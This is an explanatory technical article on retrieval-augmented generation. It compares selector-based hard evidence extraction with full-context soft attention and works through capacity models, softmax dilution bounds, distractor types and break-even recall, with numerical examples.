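# Hard evidence extraction versus soft attention over many retrieved passages in language models

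## Retrieved passages and the two ways to handle them

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It draws on knowledge stored in its parameters during training and on the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens. The stored knowledge is broad, but it becomes outdated, and a user cannot trace a statement back to its source. Question-answering systems therefore often run a search first and place the results in the context window with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced this arrangement under the name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

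A search returns much more text than an answer needs. The system can pass all of it to the model and rely on attention, the model's internal weighting of the input tokens, to pick out what matters. Or it can run a separate step that extracts the relevant sentences and passes only those to the model. Irrelevant text can draw the model's attention away from the evidence, while an extraction step can discard a sentence the answer depends on. Which risk is worse depends a good deal on how much irrelevant text there is.

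### From a search to an answer

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline for searching computational linguistics papers, and its early steps are typical. They converted 114,475 papers to plain text and split each at section boundaries into chunks of 500 to 5,000 characters. They put the section titles at the start of each chunk to give the search more to match. They indexed the chunks for both keyword search and embedding search (an embedding is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together). For each query, they took the five best-matching chunks.

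Such a chunk is usually called a passage or segment, and most experiments use passages of 100 to a few hundred tokens. The reader is the language model that produces the answer from the text it receives. An evidence span is the exact stretch of text, often a single sentence, that supports the answer. Some systems put a selector between search and reader, which is a model or rule that decides which spans the reader receives. Many systems have no selector. *ArcAligner* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as joining the top-ranked passages into one prompt and relying on attention to integrate them.

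Much of the text a search returns is irrelevant, and the share varies widely between passages. Recski and colleagues annotated 100 query-chunk pairs by hand and found nothing relevant in 53 of the chunks. For one query about parsing algorithms, the annotators cut a 4,700-character description to a single 92-character sentence but kept 1,447 of the 1,902 characters in another paper's introduction. A rule that always keeps a fixed share of the text would keep far too much or far too little of at least one of them.

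Systems used to have to trim retrieved text to fit the context window. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) note in *The First Drop of Ink* that context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens to more than a million. At the passage length in their experiments, 100 to 150 tokens, a 4,000-token window holds about thirty passages and a 128,000-token window about a thousand. A system can now keep everything it retrieves, so deleting text is worthwhile only if it improves answers or lowers cost.

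*CURATOR* (Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the question "Which river flows through the city that hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics?" Answering it requires two retrieved sentences, one stating that London hosted the Games and another stating that the Thames flows through London. The second looks irrelevant because the question mentions neither London nor the Thames. The search might also return a passage about the Seine, which flows through Paris, host of the 2024 Games.

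### What attention does with the passages

The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. In each of its layers, every token gathers information from the tokens before it, and attention weights fix the proportions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the design, gives the rule, which for a single token comes to this:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}}, \qquad s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

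The query $q$ is a vector computed from the token that is gathering information, which is the last token of the input when the reader is about to answer. The key $k_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$, one of the $n$ tokens available. Their dot product $q \cdot k_j$ is large when the two match well. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, gives the attention score $s_j$ and keeps scores from growing with $d$. The left-hand formula, called softmax, raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the shares $a_j$ add up to one. Each token also has a value vector, the content it passes on, and the output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its share $a_j$. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and a model stacks many layers.

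Each of the three Olympics passages can be treated as a single token, with invented scores of 2.5 for the London sentence, 3 for the Thames sentence and 1 for the Seine passage. The powers of $e$ are 12.18, 20.09 and 2.72, and dividing each by their total, 34.99, gives weights of 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08. The attention mass on the evidence, meaning the share that falls on the two sentences the answer needs, is 0.92. The Thames sentence scores 2 points higher than the Seine passage, and this margin gives it about 7.4 times ($e^2$) as much weight.

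The Seine passage keeps its 8% weight, and it would keep some weight even with a score of minus 20, because no power of $e$ is zero. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) state in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that a softmax weight cannot be exactly zero unless a mask blocks the position.

### Two meanings of "hard"

Soft attention leaves all the retrieved text in the input and relies on attention weights, which are never zero, to favour the evidence. Giving the reader every passage, or a whole document, untrimmed is called full-context reading. Hard extraction deletes everything except selected spans before the reader receives the text. Deleted text gets no attention score and cannot influence any layer, so if the selector deletes needed evidence by mistake, the reader's attention cannot recover it.

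Theorists use "hard attention" to mean a simpler rule that replaces softmax inside the attention layer, rather than evidence extraction. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) recounts that researchers adopted such rules because softmax's exponentials are awkward to analyse. Unique hard attention puts all the weight on one top-scoring position, while average hard attention splits it equally among the positions that tie for the top. Yang and colleagues show that softmax can approximate average hard attention if the scores are divided by a small enough temperature, which depends on the gap between the top score and the rest. Under any of these rules, a head that ignores the London sentence leaves it in the input, where another head may attend to it.

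The table applies the different rules to the same three scores.

| Rule | London hosted the 2012 Games (score 2.5) | The Thames flows through London (score 3) | The Seine flows through Paris (score 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Sparsemax | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Unique hard attention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extraction of both evidence sentences, then softmax | 0.38 | 0.62 | deleted |

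Martins and Astudillo (2016) introduced sparsemax in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, an early proposal for attention that can ignore a position completely. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold (2.25 in this case) from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the positive results add up to one. An early example of extraction appeared the same year. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one network to pick a few phrases out of a beer review and another to predict the rating from those phrases alone. The selection had to be short but still sufficient to predict the rating without the rest of the review.

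Later papers use these terms inconsistently. *ArcAligner* distinguishes "hard" compression, which shortens the text, from "soft" compression, which replaces passages with learned vectors. In *DeepResearch-Slice*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call their method a "hard attention" mechanism, but it deletes text and leaves the reader's layers unchanged, so it is hard extraction as defined above.

### Forms of extraction

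Lu and colleagues train a small selector to predict triples of numbers (document, start token, end token), and ordinary code copies out the corresponding text. This method can select the wrong text, but it cannot produce text that isn't in the documents. Recski and colleagues instead use a classifier that labels every token as evidence or not, then joins the labelled tokens into spans. The raw spans are fragmented, so they drop those shorter than 10 characters and merge neighbours no more than 20 characters apart. *Provence* (2025) also treats pruning retrieved text as a labelling task, and uses the same model to rerank the passages.

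Other selectors score whole sentences. Dasgupta and colleagues score each candidate, which may be a sentence, a few sentences or a table cell, by how likely it is to be evidence. The system then adds candidates, highest score first, until it reaches a fixed token budget. Scoring each candidate separately can miss evidence. In the Olympics example, a model given only the question and the Thames sentence has little basis for scoring that sentence highly. Including all the other candidates in the input would help, but the model would then have to process the full text once per candidate, and one retrieval can produce hundreds of them. Dasgupta and colleagues instead score all the candidates together in a single pass. *EnComp* (2026) also avoids repeated passes. It encodes the question with a passage once and estimates how much removing each sentence would weaken the passage as a source for the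 answer. Because it processes one passage at a time, it cannot detect a link between two passages, such as the one from London to the Thames.

The remaining approach is to have a language model quote the evidence. In *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the model reasons about the passages before it writes out the evidence, because extracting without reasoning first risks losing crucial clues. In *Aligning Extraction and Generation for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a single model extracts sentences and then generates the answer. Quoting counts as hard extraction only if the reader can no longer see the original passages when it answers.

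Quoting is also less reliable than it looks. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce spans from contracts, scientific articles, source code and random key strings. When the models failed, they tended either to switch to a plausible wrong token mid-span or to continue past the end of the span. In question answering, a wrong digit does harm even though a wrong "a" or "the" does not.

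Recski and colleagues compared these kinds of selector on their 100 annotated pairs, scoring how closely each one's selected words matched those of human annotators (word-level F1, where 100 is a perfect match). A token classifier with 150 million parameters scored 53.6, and the best of the much larger language models they prompted to quote scored 48.7. The test uses 20 synthetic queries and relies on the researchers' own judgement of relevance, so the ranking of the two matters less than the fact that both disagreed with the annotators about many words.

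### What the other passages contain

Unhelpful text can still make a model's answers worse, and how much depends on its content. Neutral filler is unrelated to the question. Gao and colleagues use repeated sentences such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." They also use arbitrary Wikipedia passages, which are equally irrelevant but look more like real search results.

A related distractor is on the topic of the question but lacks the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give the example of a passage with the birth date of Robert Todd Lincoln, Abraham Lincoln's eldest son, for the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born. The Seine passage is also a related distractor. Many papers call this a "hard distractor", but "hard" has a different meaning there than in "hard evidence extraction".

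A conflicting distractor gives a different answer to the same question. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a dataset in which some passages date the founding of the University of Warsaw to 1816 and others to different years. A passage claiming that Madrid hosted the 2012 Olympics would be a conflicting distractor for the river question. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reproduces these contrasts with simple text. The evidence is the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the surrounding text contains random words, codes for other nouns, or a different code for the river.

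Real searches return many passages of the harmful kinds. According to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a quarter of unambiguous factual questions put to Google bring back conflicting evidence. Amiraz and colleagues measured how misleading irrelevant passages are by giving a model a question with one such passage, telling it to abstain if the passage did not contain the answer, and recording the probability that it answered anyway. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, irrelevant passages near the top of the search ranking misled more than those further down, and the other models they tried, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, showed similar trends. Adding a reranker, another model that re-sorts the top results, made the irrelevant passages in the top five more misleading on average, because the ones that remain after a better search look most like answers.

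### Splitting accuracy into two factors

Lu and colleagues write the accuracy of a search-and-answer system as a product:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(R) \times P(U \mid R)$$

$R$ is the event that the search retrieved the evidence, and $U$ is the event that the reader used it. If the search finds the evidence for 80 of 100 questions and the reader uses it for 60 of those 80, the accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Hard extraction trims the passages after the search, so it cannot change $P(R)$, and its comparison with soft attention concerns $P(U \mid R)$. Lu and colleagues isolated this factor by placing the evidence in the input themselves, which fixes $P(R)$ at 1, and adding varying amounts of noise. Accuracy fell as the noise grew. They argue that extraction avoids this decline because its success does not depend on the number of passages, but this claim rests on assumptions about the selector.

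Lu and colleagues count retrieval as successful when at least one passage contains sufficient evidence, but no single passage does for the river question, so $R$ has to mean that the search found every span the answer needs. The product also omits what the reader learned in training. A reader that learned who hosted the 2012 Games can answer from the Thames sentence alone, or with no passages at all, so measured accuracy can exceed the product.

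A selector splits the second factor, $P(U \mid R)$, into two. Let $K$ be the event that the selector keeps every needed span. Then, memory aside, $P(U \mid R)$ equals $P(K \mid R)$ times the probability that the reader uses the evidence once it has arrived. Dasgupta and colleagues report two measures related to $K$. Evidence recall is the fraction of the evidence spans that the selector keeps, and complete-set coverage is the fraction of questions for which it keeps them all. A selector that keeps the Thames sentence and drops the London one scores one half on recall for that question and zero on coverage. The gap between the two measures widens with the number of spans. If a selector keeps each needed span nine times in ten, independently, it keeps both of two spans 81% of the time and all of four spans only 66% of the time. Full-context reading deletes nothing, so its $P(K \mid R)$ is 1.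 Extraction can beat it on accuracy only if the reader uses the evidence often enough in the shorter text to make up for the spans the selector lost.

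## A model in which extraction wins as noise grows, and what it assumes

Lu and colleagues use a small probabilistic model to argue that extraction withstands any amount of noise. The model is too simple to predict a real system's accuracy, and they do not measure either of its two main quantities, but it reduces the comparison between extraction and soft attention to one inequality. Some of the assumptions behind that inequality matter much more than others.

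### Capacity against recall

Suppose a search returns $N$ passages and exactly one contains the evidence. Lu and colleagues give the reader's attention a finite capacity of $T$ passages. When $N$ is much larger than $T$, they treat reading as random sampling: the reader takes in $T$ of the $N$ passages, and the evidence is among them with probability $T/N$. Let $c$ be the probability that the reader answers correctly once it has taken in the evidence. Full-context reading then succeeds with probability

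$$P_{\text{full}} \approx \frac{T}{N} \cdot c$$

If $N$ is smaller than $T$, the reader takes in everything and the first factor is 1. As $N$ grows past $T$, the factor shrinks towards zero, however well the reader reasons.

With extraction, the selector keeps the evidence with probability $q$, its recall, and the reader receives only what the selector kept:

$$P_{\text{extract}} \geq q \cdot c$$

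This is a lower bound, since a reader that never receives the evidence may still answer correctly from what it learned in training. $N$ does not appear in it. The factor $c$ cancels, so extraction wins whenever $q > T/N$, or equivalently $N > T/q$.

This example uses invented values of $T = 20$ and $q = 0.7$ and leaves out $c$. With 10 passages, full-context reading scores 1, while extraction scores 0.7 because it discards the evidence for three questions in ten. Even a perfect selector could only tie below 20 passages, since full-context reading already scores 1 there. With $q = 0.7$, the two methods tie at $20/0.7$, or about 29 passages. With 100 passages, full-context reading scores 0.2 and extraction still scores 0.7.

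At 100 to 150 tokens per passage, 29 passages total between 3,000 and 4,400 tokens, which is a short input for a current model. If $T$ were 500, the crossover would move to about 714 passages, or 70,000 to 107,000 tokens. So the model predicts that a crossover exists but not where it is. Lu and colleagues' test results favour extraction, but they come from a single retrieval setting and don't show how accuracy changes with $N$.

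### Distractors that get past the selector

The floor $q \cdot c$ assumes that the reader receives only the evidence, but real selectors also keep text they should have deleted. *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?* (Li and Ouyang, 2024) simulates selectors with one rate for keeping evidence sentences and another for keeping distractors. The capacity model can be extended with the same two rates. Lu and colleagues do not make this extension, so the figures that follow are calculated from invented values.

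Let the selector wrongly keep each distractor with probability $f$. On average the reader then receives the evidence plus $f(N-1)$ distractors. If the same capacity limit applies to this shorter input, the success rate becomes

$$P_{\text{extract}} \approx q \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{T}{1 + f(N-1)}\right) \cdot c$$

With $f = 0.05$ and 100 passages, the reader receives about 6 passages and success stays at 0.7. The surviving text reaches the reader's capacity of 20 passages at $N = 381$, and success falls as $N$ grows further. At $N = 1{,}000$, the reader receives about 51 passages and success is about 0.27. At $N = 10{,}000$, success is 0.03.

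Extraction still scores far above full-context reading, which scores 0.02 at 1,000 passages. The ratio of extraction's score to full-context reading's tends to $q/f$, here 14, as $N$ grows. But both scores tend to zero, so extraction no longer has a guaranteed floor. On this calculation, extraction keeps winning at large $N$ as long as $q$ exceeds $f$, meaning that the selector keeps evidence at a higher rate than noise. A selector can easily meet this condition and still leave the answers poor.

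An $f$ of 0.05 may also be optimistic. In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut retrieved documents into 500-character snippets and set a filter to retain 95% of the relevant ones. On one of their two collections, the filter removed only 22% of the text when it scored snippets by embedding similarity and 47% when GPT-4o rated their relevance, so it kept between 53% and 78%. How much of the kept text was noise depends on how many snippets were relevant to begin with, but $f$ could be 0.5 or more. With $q = 0.95$ and $f = 0.5$, extraction's advantage never exceeds a factor of 1.9.

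The formula also gives every surviving distractor the same weight. Distractors that survive a selector tend to resemble evidence, and Amiraz and colleagues found that these mislead readers most. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen 2.5 7B five passages, one relevant and four weakly distracting, and accuracy ranged from 79% to 83% depending on the position of the relevant passage. Accuracy fell by about 6 points when they replaced one weak distractor with a strong one, a passage that on its own would lead the model to answer more than 80% of the time when it should abstain. $N$ was 5 throughout, so the capacity formula predicts no change. With embedding search, more than 60% of questions had at least one strong distractor in the top ten results. The plateau at 0.7 that the formula gives up to $N = 381$ is therefore optimistic.

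### Recall when the selector has a budget

Lu and colleagues treat $q$ as a constant. This is right for a selector that judges each passage alone against a fixed cutoff, because whether the evidence clears the cutoff doesn't depend on how many other passages there are. Their own selector predicts spans document by document. Chakraborty and colleagues choose $q$ in advance. They use conformal prediction, which scores a set of snippets with known relevance and sets the cutoff so that the desired share of the relevant ones passes. The guarantee carries over to new questions as long as they resemble the ones used to set the cutoff.

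However, the number of surviving distractors, $f(N-1)$, grows linearly with $N$. To cap it, a system has to keep a fixed number of top-scoring candidates, or add candidates in order of score until they fill a token budget, as Dasgupta and colleagues do. The evidence must then outrank the distractors, and each added passage is another distractor that could score higher.

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, stated this argument for embedding search. If each of $n-1$ irrelevant documents independently has probability $p$ of scoring above the relevant one, the chance that at least one does is

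$$1 - (1-p)^{n-1}$$

For $p = 0.001$ this is 9% with 100 documents and 63% with 1,000.

A selector that keeps its top 10 can tolerate nine distractors above the evidence, so it holds out longer. How much longer depends on how far the scores overlap. Suppose distractor scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and evidence scores follow a curve of the same width with mean 3. That is a good selector, with a margin of 3 standard deviations on average. The difference between an evidence score and a distractor score has mean 3 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so a given distractor outranks the evidence with probability

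$$\Phi\left(-\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.017$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On average about 1.7 distractors outrank the evidence when $N = 100$, and about 170 do when $N = 10{,}000$.

These averages make things look worse than they are for most questions, because a minority with unusually low-scoring evidence contribute most of the total. The recall of a top-10 selector is the chance that the evidence scores above the tenth-best distractor. That distractor's score is about 1.3 with 100 passages, 2.3 with 1,000 and 3.1 with 10,000, which gives a recall of about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.46. So $q$ falls with $N$, but much more slowly than $T/N$.

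The table gives the success rate under each version of the model, with $T = 20$ and the factor $c$ left out.

| Passages ($N$) | Full context, random sampling | Extraction, $q$ = 0.7, no distractors kept | Extraction, $q$ = 0.7, $f$ = 0.05 | Extraction, top 10, overlapping scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
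| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

The calculation assumes that the selector's ability to tell evidence from noise stays fixed as candidates multiply, but real selectors may get worse. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, found that rerankers help at first as they score more documents but can eventually do harm. Even a selector that doesn't get worse will tend to rank more distractors above the evidence as candidates are added. Dasgupta and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evidence span outscores a randomly chosen distractor. One minus AUROC only approximates $p$, because they pooled scores across questions. Their trained selector's AUROC improved from 0.91 with 8 candidates to 0.95 with 256. Each set contained three evidence spans, so the number of distractors that outrank a typical evidence span still rose from about 0.4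 to about 12. For the untrained selector, whose AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.68, it rose from about 1 to about 80.

### Questions that need several spans

Lu and colleagues put all the evidence in one passage. But a reader needs both the London sentence and the Thames sentence to answer the river question from the Olympics example. For such questions, *DetouR* (2026) counts a context as complete only if every needed passage reaches the reader.

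If a selector keeps each span with probability 0.7, independently, it keeps both spans 49% of the time when a question needs two, and all four 24% of the time when it needs four. With two needed spans, full-context reading also does worse, because both must be among the 20 passages the reader samples. With 100 passages the chance of that is $\frac{20 \times 19}{100 \times 99}$, or about 0.04. The crossover hardly moves, from 29 passages to about 28, because needing two spans roughly squares both methods' chances of success. At 100 passages, extraction's lead grows from a factor of 3.5 to about 13. At 10 passages, extraction now drops needed evidence for about half the questions instead of 30% of them.

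The independence assumption is a simplification. For the general case, *PRISMA* (2026) multiplies the probability of finding the first piece of evidence by the probability of finding the second given the first, and so on. The probabilities are conditional because later searches use earlier answers. Selection has a similar dependence when one span, like the Thames sentence, looks relevant only in light of another.

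Real selectors' misses are closer to independent on some tasks than on others. With a budget of 512 tokens, the selector of Dasgupta and colleagues recalled 84.7% of the evidence on a fact-checking dataset that averages 3.9 evidence units per claim. If its misses were independent, it would have selected the complete set of evidence for about 52% of claims, but it did so for 70.4%. Its misses may have clustered in a few claims, or many claims may have needed only one or two units. On financial reports, with 3.4 units per question, recall was almost the same at 84.5%, but complete-set coverage was only 58.3%, close to the 57% that independence predicts. For questions like these, the $q$ in the inequality has to be complete-set coverage, and recall alone is a poor guide to it.

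### Attention as random sampling

Each change so far has reduced extraction's lead without reversing it at large $N$. But the entire lead depends on the assumption that the reader samples passages at random.

Random sampling means that the reader is no more likely to take in the evidence than any distractor. Attention weights depend on scores, however, and training pushes those scores to favour relevant text. Suppose instead that the reader ranks passages exactly as well as the top-10 selector did, with the same overlapping bell curves, and takes in its best 20. It would then take in the evidence 98% of the time with 100 passages, 83% with 1,000 and 55% with 10,000. The selector managed 96%, 75% and 46%. Full-context reading now does better at every one of these lengths, simply because 20 places are more than 10. On this version of the model, extraction can only win if the selector discriminates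 better than the reader's attention, or if the extra text harms the reader in some way that a capacity limit doesn't capture. (The softmax formula sets limits of its own on how well attention can discriminate.)

In tests, readers do not appear to sample passages at random. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, a 2026 comparison, Qwen2.5-14B failed to locate the evidence in 36% of cases when it read the full context of a controlled benchmark. On the multi-hop dataset HotpotQA, the failure rate ranged from 0.5% to 1.5% across models. A single capacity could explain both figures only if the content of the other passages matters as much as their number.

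Reader models also fail after they have found the evidence. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about long visual documents, with three retrieved pages as input, which should be well within any estimate of $T$. Even when those pages included all the evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower than it did with only the evidence pages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

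There is a way to drop $T$ altogether. Li and Ouyang recommend running a reader three times: with no passages, with all of them, and with only the evidence. Call the scores $A_{\text{none}}$, $A_{\text{full}}$ and $A_{\text{gold}}$. Suppose a selector delivers exactly the evidence with probability $q$ and otherwise delivers nothing. Its reader then scores $q A_{\text{gold}} + (1-q) A_{\text{none}}$ on average, which beats full-context reading when

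$$q > \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

The right-hand side is a break-even recall that replaces $T/N$. Li and Ouyang do not compute it, but it can be calculated from their scores on 500 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with roughly 37 sentences, two or three of which were evidence. The scores are word-overlap F1, where 1 is a perfect answer.

| Reader | No passages | All passages | Evidence only | Break-even recall |
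|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.828 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.298 | 0.545 | 0.671 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.260 | 0.151 | 0.627 | below 0 |

A selector with a recall of 0.7 would slightly help Llama and hurt GPT-4o-mini. Mistral did worse with all the passages than with none, so it would gain from any selector, even one that deleted every passage. The capacity model cannot produce Mistral's result, because in that model distractors crowd out the evidence but never make a reader do worse than it would from memory alone.

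These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the break-even recall seems to be higher for stronger ones. In *VELD-QA*, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points below their evidence-only scores when the three retrieved pages included all the evidence, but 35 to 39 points below when an evidence page was missing. If deleting an evidence page by mistake lowers the score as much as never retrieving it, a selector would have to keep the complete evidence for between 88% and 95% of questions to break even. Three pages is a very small $N$, though, and the break-even recall could be much lower with three hundred.

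### Conditions that favour each approach

How quickly it drops depends on the shape of the reader's decline, which theorists disagree about. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related choice between having one model read a whole text and having several models each read a chunk while another combines their findings. The paper defines loss as the negative logarithm of the share of the ideal score a system retains, and assumes that a single reader's loss grows faster than linearly with length. With chunks of a fixed size, loss grows only linearly, so beyond some length the chunked system must have the lower loss.

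This decline is far steeper than $T/N$. A reader that succeeds 20% of the time with 100 passages would succeed 2% of the time with 1,000 under $T/N$. If its loss grew only in proportion to length, it would succeed about once in ten million tries. Xu and colleagues also note that splitting fails at any length when the answer depends on links between chunks that no chunk's reader can report. Selectors that judge passages one at a time have the same weakness.

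Both approaches also need the search to have found the evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) sorted the errors of six search agents, language models that issue their own queries over many steps. In five of the six, most errors came from evidence that the agent had never retrieved. Lu and colleagues treat each extra passage as noise, but in practice it may be the one with the answer, so a reader that tolerates a large $N$ also allows a wider search. Widening the search helps only up to a point. Cuconasu and colleagues found that with a reranker, the share of questions with at least one relevant passage soon levelled off, and they saw little reason to go beyond ten passages.

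When the evidence is present, extraction should win if the reader scores well below its evidence-only level on the full set of passages and the selector's complete-set coverage exceeds the break-even recall at the $N$ and token budget the system uses. The distractors the selector keeps must also be few enough to fit within the reader's capacity and must not mislead it.

Full-context reading should win when $N$ is small for the given reader, or at any $N$ where attention ranks the passages about as well as the selector does. It also has the advantage when the pieces of evidence look relevant only in combination. A break-even recall of 0.9 is hard to reach on such questions. If the selector misses spans independently, it would need to keep each one 95% of the time for an answer that takes two spans, and more than 97% of the time for one that takes four.

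## What the softmax formula predicts as distractors accumulate

The capacity model takes the reader's capacity as given. The softmax formula lets us calculate the capacity of a single attention head, which depends on how close the distractors' attention scores are to the evidence's score.

### The dilution bound

Suppose the evidence is one token with score $s_*$, and at least $m$ distractor tokens score no more than $D$ points below it. Each of them adds at least $e^{s_*-D}$ to the softmax denominator. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_*}$ gives a ceiling on the evidence's weight:

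$$a_* \le \frac{1}{1 + m e^{-D}}$$

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this score dilution. If $D$ stays fixed while $m$ grows with the context, the evidence's weight goes to zero, even if no distractor outscores it.

To keep half the weight, the evidence needs $m e^{-D} \le 1$, or a margin of at least $\ln m$. This is 6.9 points for a thousand distractor tokens and 11.5 for a hundred thousand. Keeping 90% takes another 2.2 points. Bansal and colleagues also prove the converse, that the evidence keeps a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ if every distractor in a context of $T$ tokens scores at least $\ln\frac{(T-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$ below it. To guarantee a given weight in the worst case, the margin must therefore grow with the logarithm of the context length.

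The margin needed to keep a given weight on the evidence grows with the logarithm of the number of distractors, so ten times as many distractors require only 2.3 more points. But a trained head cannot raise its margins indefinitely. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) considers a head whose input vectors have length at most 1. Its learned matrices can stretch them only by a limited factor, so every score lies between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, and no margin can exceed $2\sigma$. Past roughly $e^{2\sigma}$ tokens, the head cannot put more than half its weight on any one token, whatever the text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists this effect, under the name "softmax crowding", among the reasons why usable context grows more slowly than nominal context.

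When $m$ is much larger than $e^D$, the ceiling is close to $e^D/m$. This has the same form as the capacity model's $T/N$, with $e^D$ as the capacity. A margin of 8 gives a capacity of about 2,980, and a margin of 2.5 gives about 12. The capacity is in tokens if the evidence is a single token, and in passages if the evidence passage is as long as each distractor. One head can therefore have a large capacity for filler and a much smaller one for related distractors.

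### Filler and related distractors in one context

Gao and colleagues extend the formula to a context that mixes the two. Let the context hold $G$ evidence tokens and $T_d$ distractor tokens. A share $p$ of the distractor tokens comes from related distractors, which score $D_r$ below the evidence, and the rest is filler, which scores $D_f$ below it. Leaving out the question and instructions, for which they carry an extra term, the weight on the evidence passage is

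$$a(p) = \frac{G}{G + (1-p)\,T_d\, e^{-D_f} + p\,T_d\, e^{-D_r}}$$

Each filler token replaced with related text adds the same amount to the softmax denominator, so the denominator grows linearly. The attention weight on the evidence is inversely proportional to the denominator, so it follows a convex curve, falling steeply at first and then flattening. The first few related distractors therefore cause most of the drop.

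Gao and colleagues measured these margins in Llama-3.1-8B on retrieval heads, the 1–2% of heads that do most to locate relevant text in the context. For each setting, they used 50 questions to choose the heads and another 150 to measure the margins. Filler scored 7 to 10 points below the evidence, while related distractors scored only 2 to 3 points below. The average gap between the two margins was 5.83, so a related token adds about 340 times as much to the denominator as a filler token. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the average gap was 6.52.

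Gao and colleagues chose heads by ranking each head's raw score for the evidence, because at 128,000 tokens many attention weights were too small for the computer to represent. Adding a constant to all of a head's scores does not change its softmax weights, so a high raw score does not by itself mean that the head favours the evidence. The margins avoid this problem because they are differences between scores, and the constant cancels.

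Their lemma also sets $G$ to 1 because the evidence passage is short compared with the distractors. This mistake matters because the formula weighs $G$ against the distractor total after the exponential discount, which can be small. The table compares an evidence passage of 125 tokens with the lemma's count of 1, assuming 128,000 distractor tokens and margins of 8 for filler and 2.5 for related distractors.

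| Share of related distractors | Weight on evidence, 125 tokens | Weight on evidence, count set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.023 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.023 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 0.012 | 0.0001 |

With the count set to 1, the head seems to lose the evidence even in pure filler. With the correct count, it still attends well to the evidence among 128,000 tokens of filler, but its attention to the evidence falls by half when related distractors replace about 1.6% of those tokens, or roughly sixteen passages. The curve is still convex after the correction, with the first 10% of related distractors causing 88% of the total fall.

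The margins are averages over whole passages, and they vary. The gap between them shrank from 8.0 with 1% related distractors to 4.1 with 90%. Gao and colleagues take this as support for their account, because it means the earliest related distractors have the largest advantage over filler. Because the gap changes, the table is an approximation.

If all 128,000 distractor tokens are related, the formula gives the evidence a weight of 0.012. Extraction that wrongly keeps 5% of those tokens raises the weight to 0.19, and extraction that keeps 1% raises it to 0.54, so most of the gain comes from removing the last few percent. Removing filler helps much less. With 10% related distractors, removing every filler token raises the weight only from 0.103 to 0.106.

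### Why a lower temperature did not help

Dividing every score by a temperature below 1 widens the margins between scores, so it should return some weight to the evidence. Gao and colleagues tried a temperature of 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset with a mixture of filler and related distractors. The lower temperature reduced accuracy at every share of related distractors they tested. They attribute this to the model having learned its weights at a temperature of 1, so that changing the temperature afterwards disturbs computations that depend on it, even where the attention pattern looks better.

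With the margins used in the table and 10% related distractors, the formula predicts that lowering the temperature to 0.9 raises the evidence's weight only from 0.10 to 0.13. A much lower temperature would raise it further in this head but would presumably also disturb the rest of the model more.

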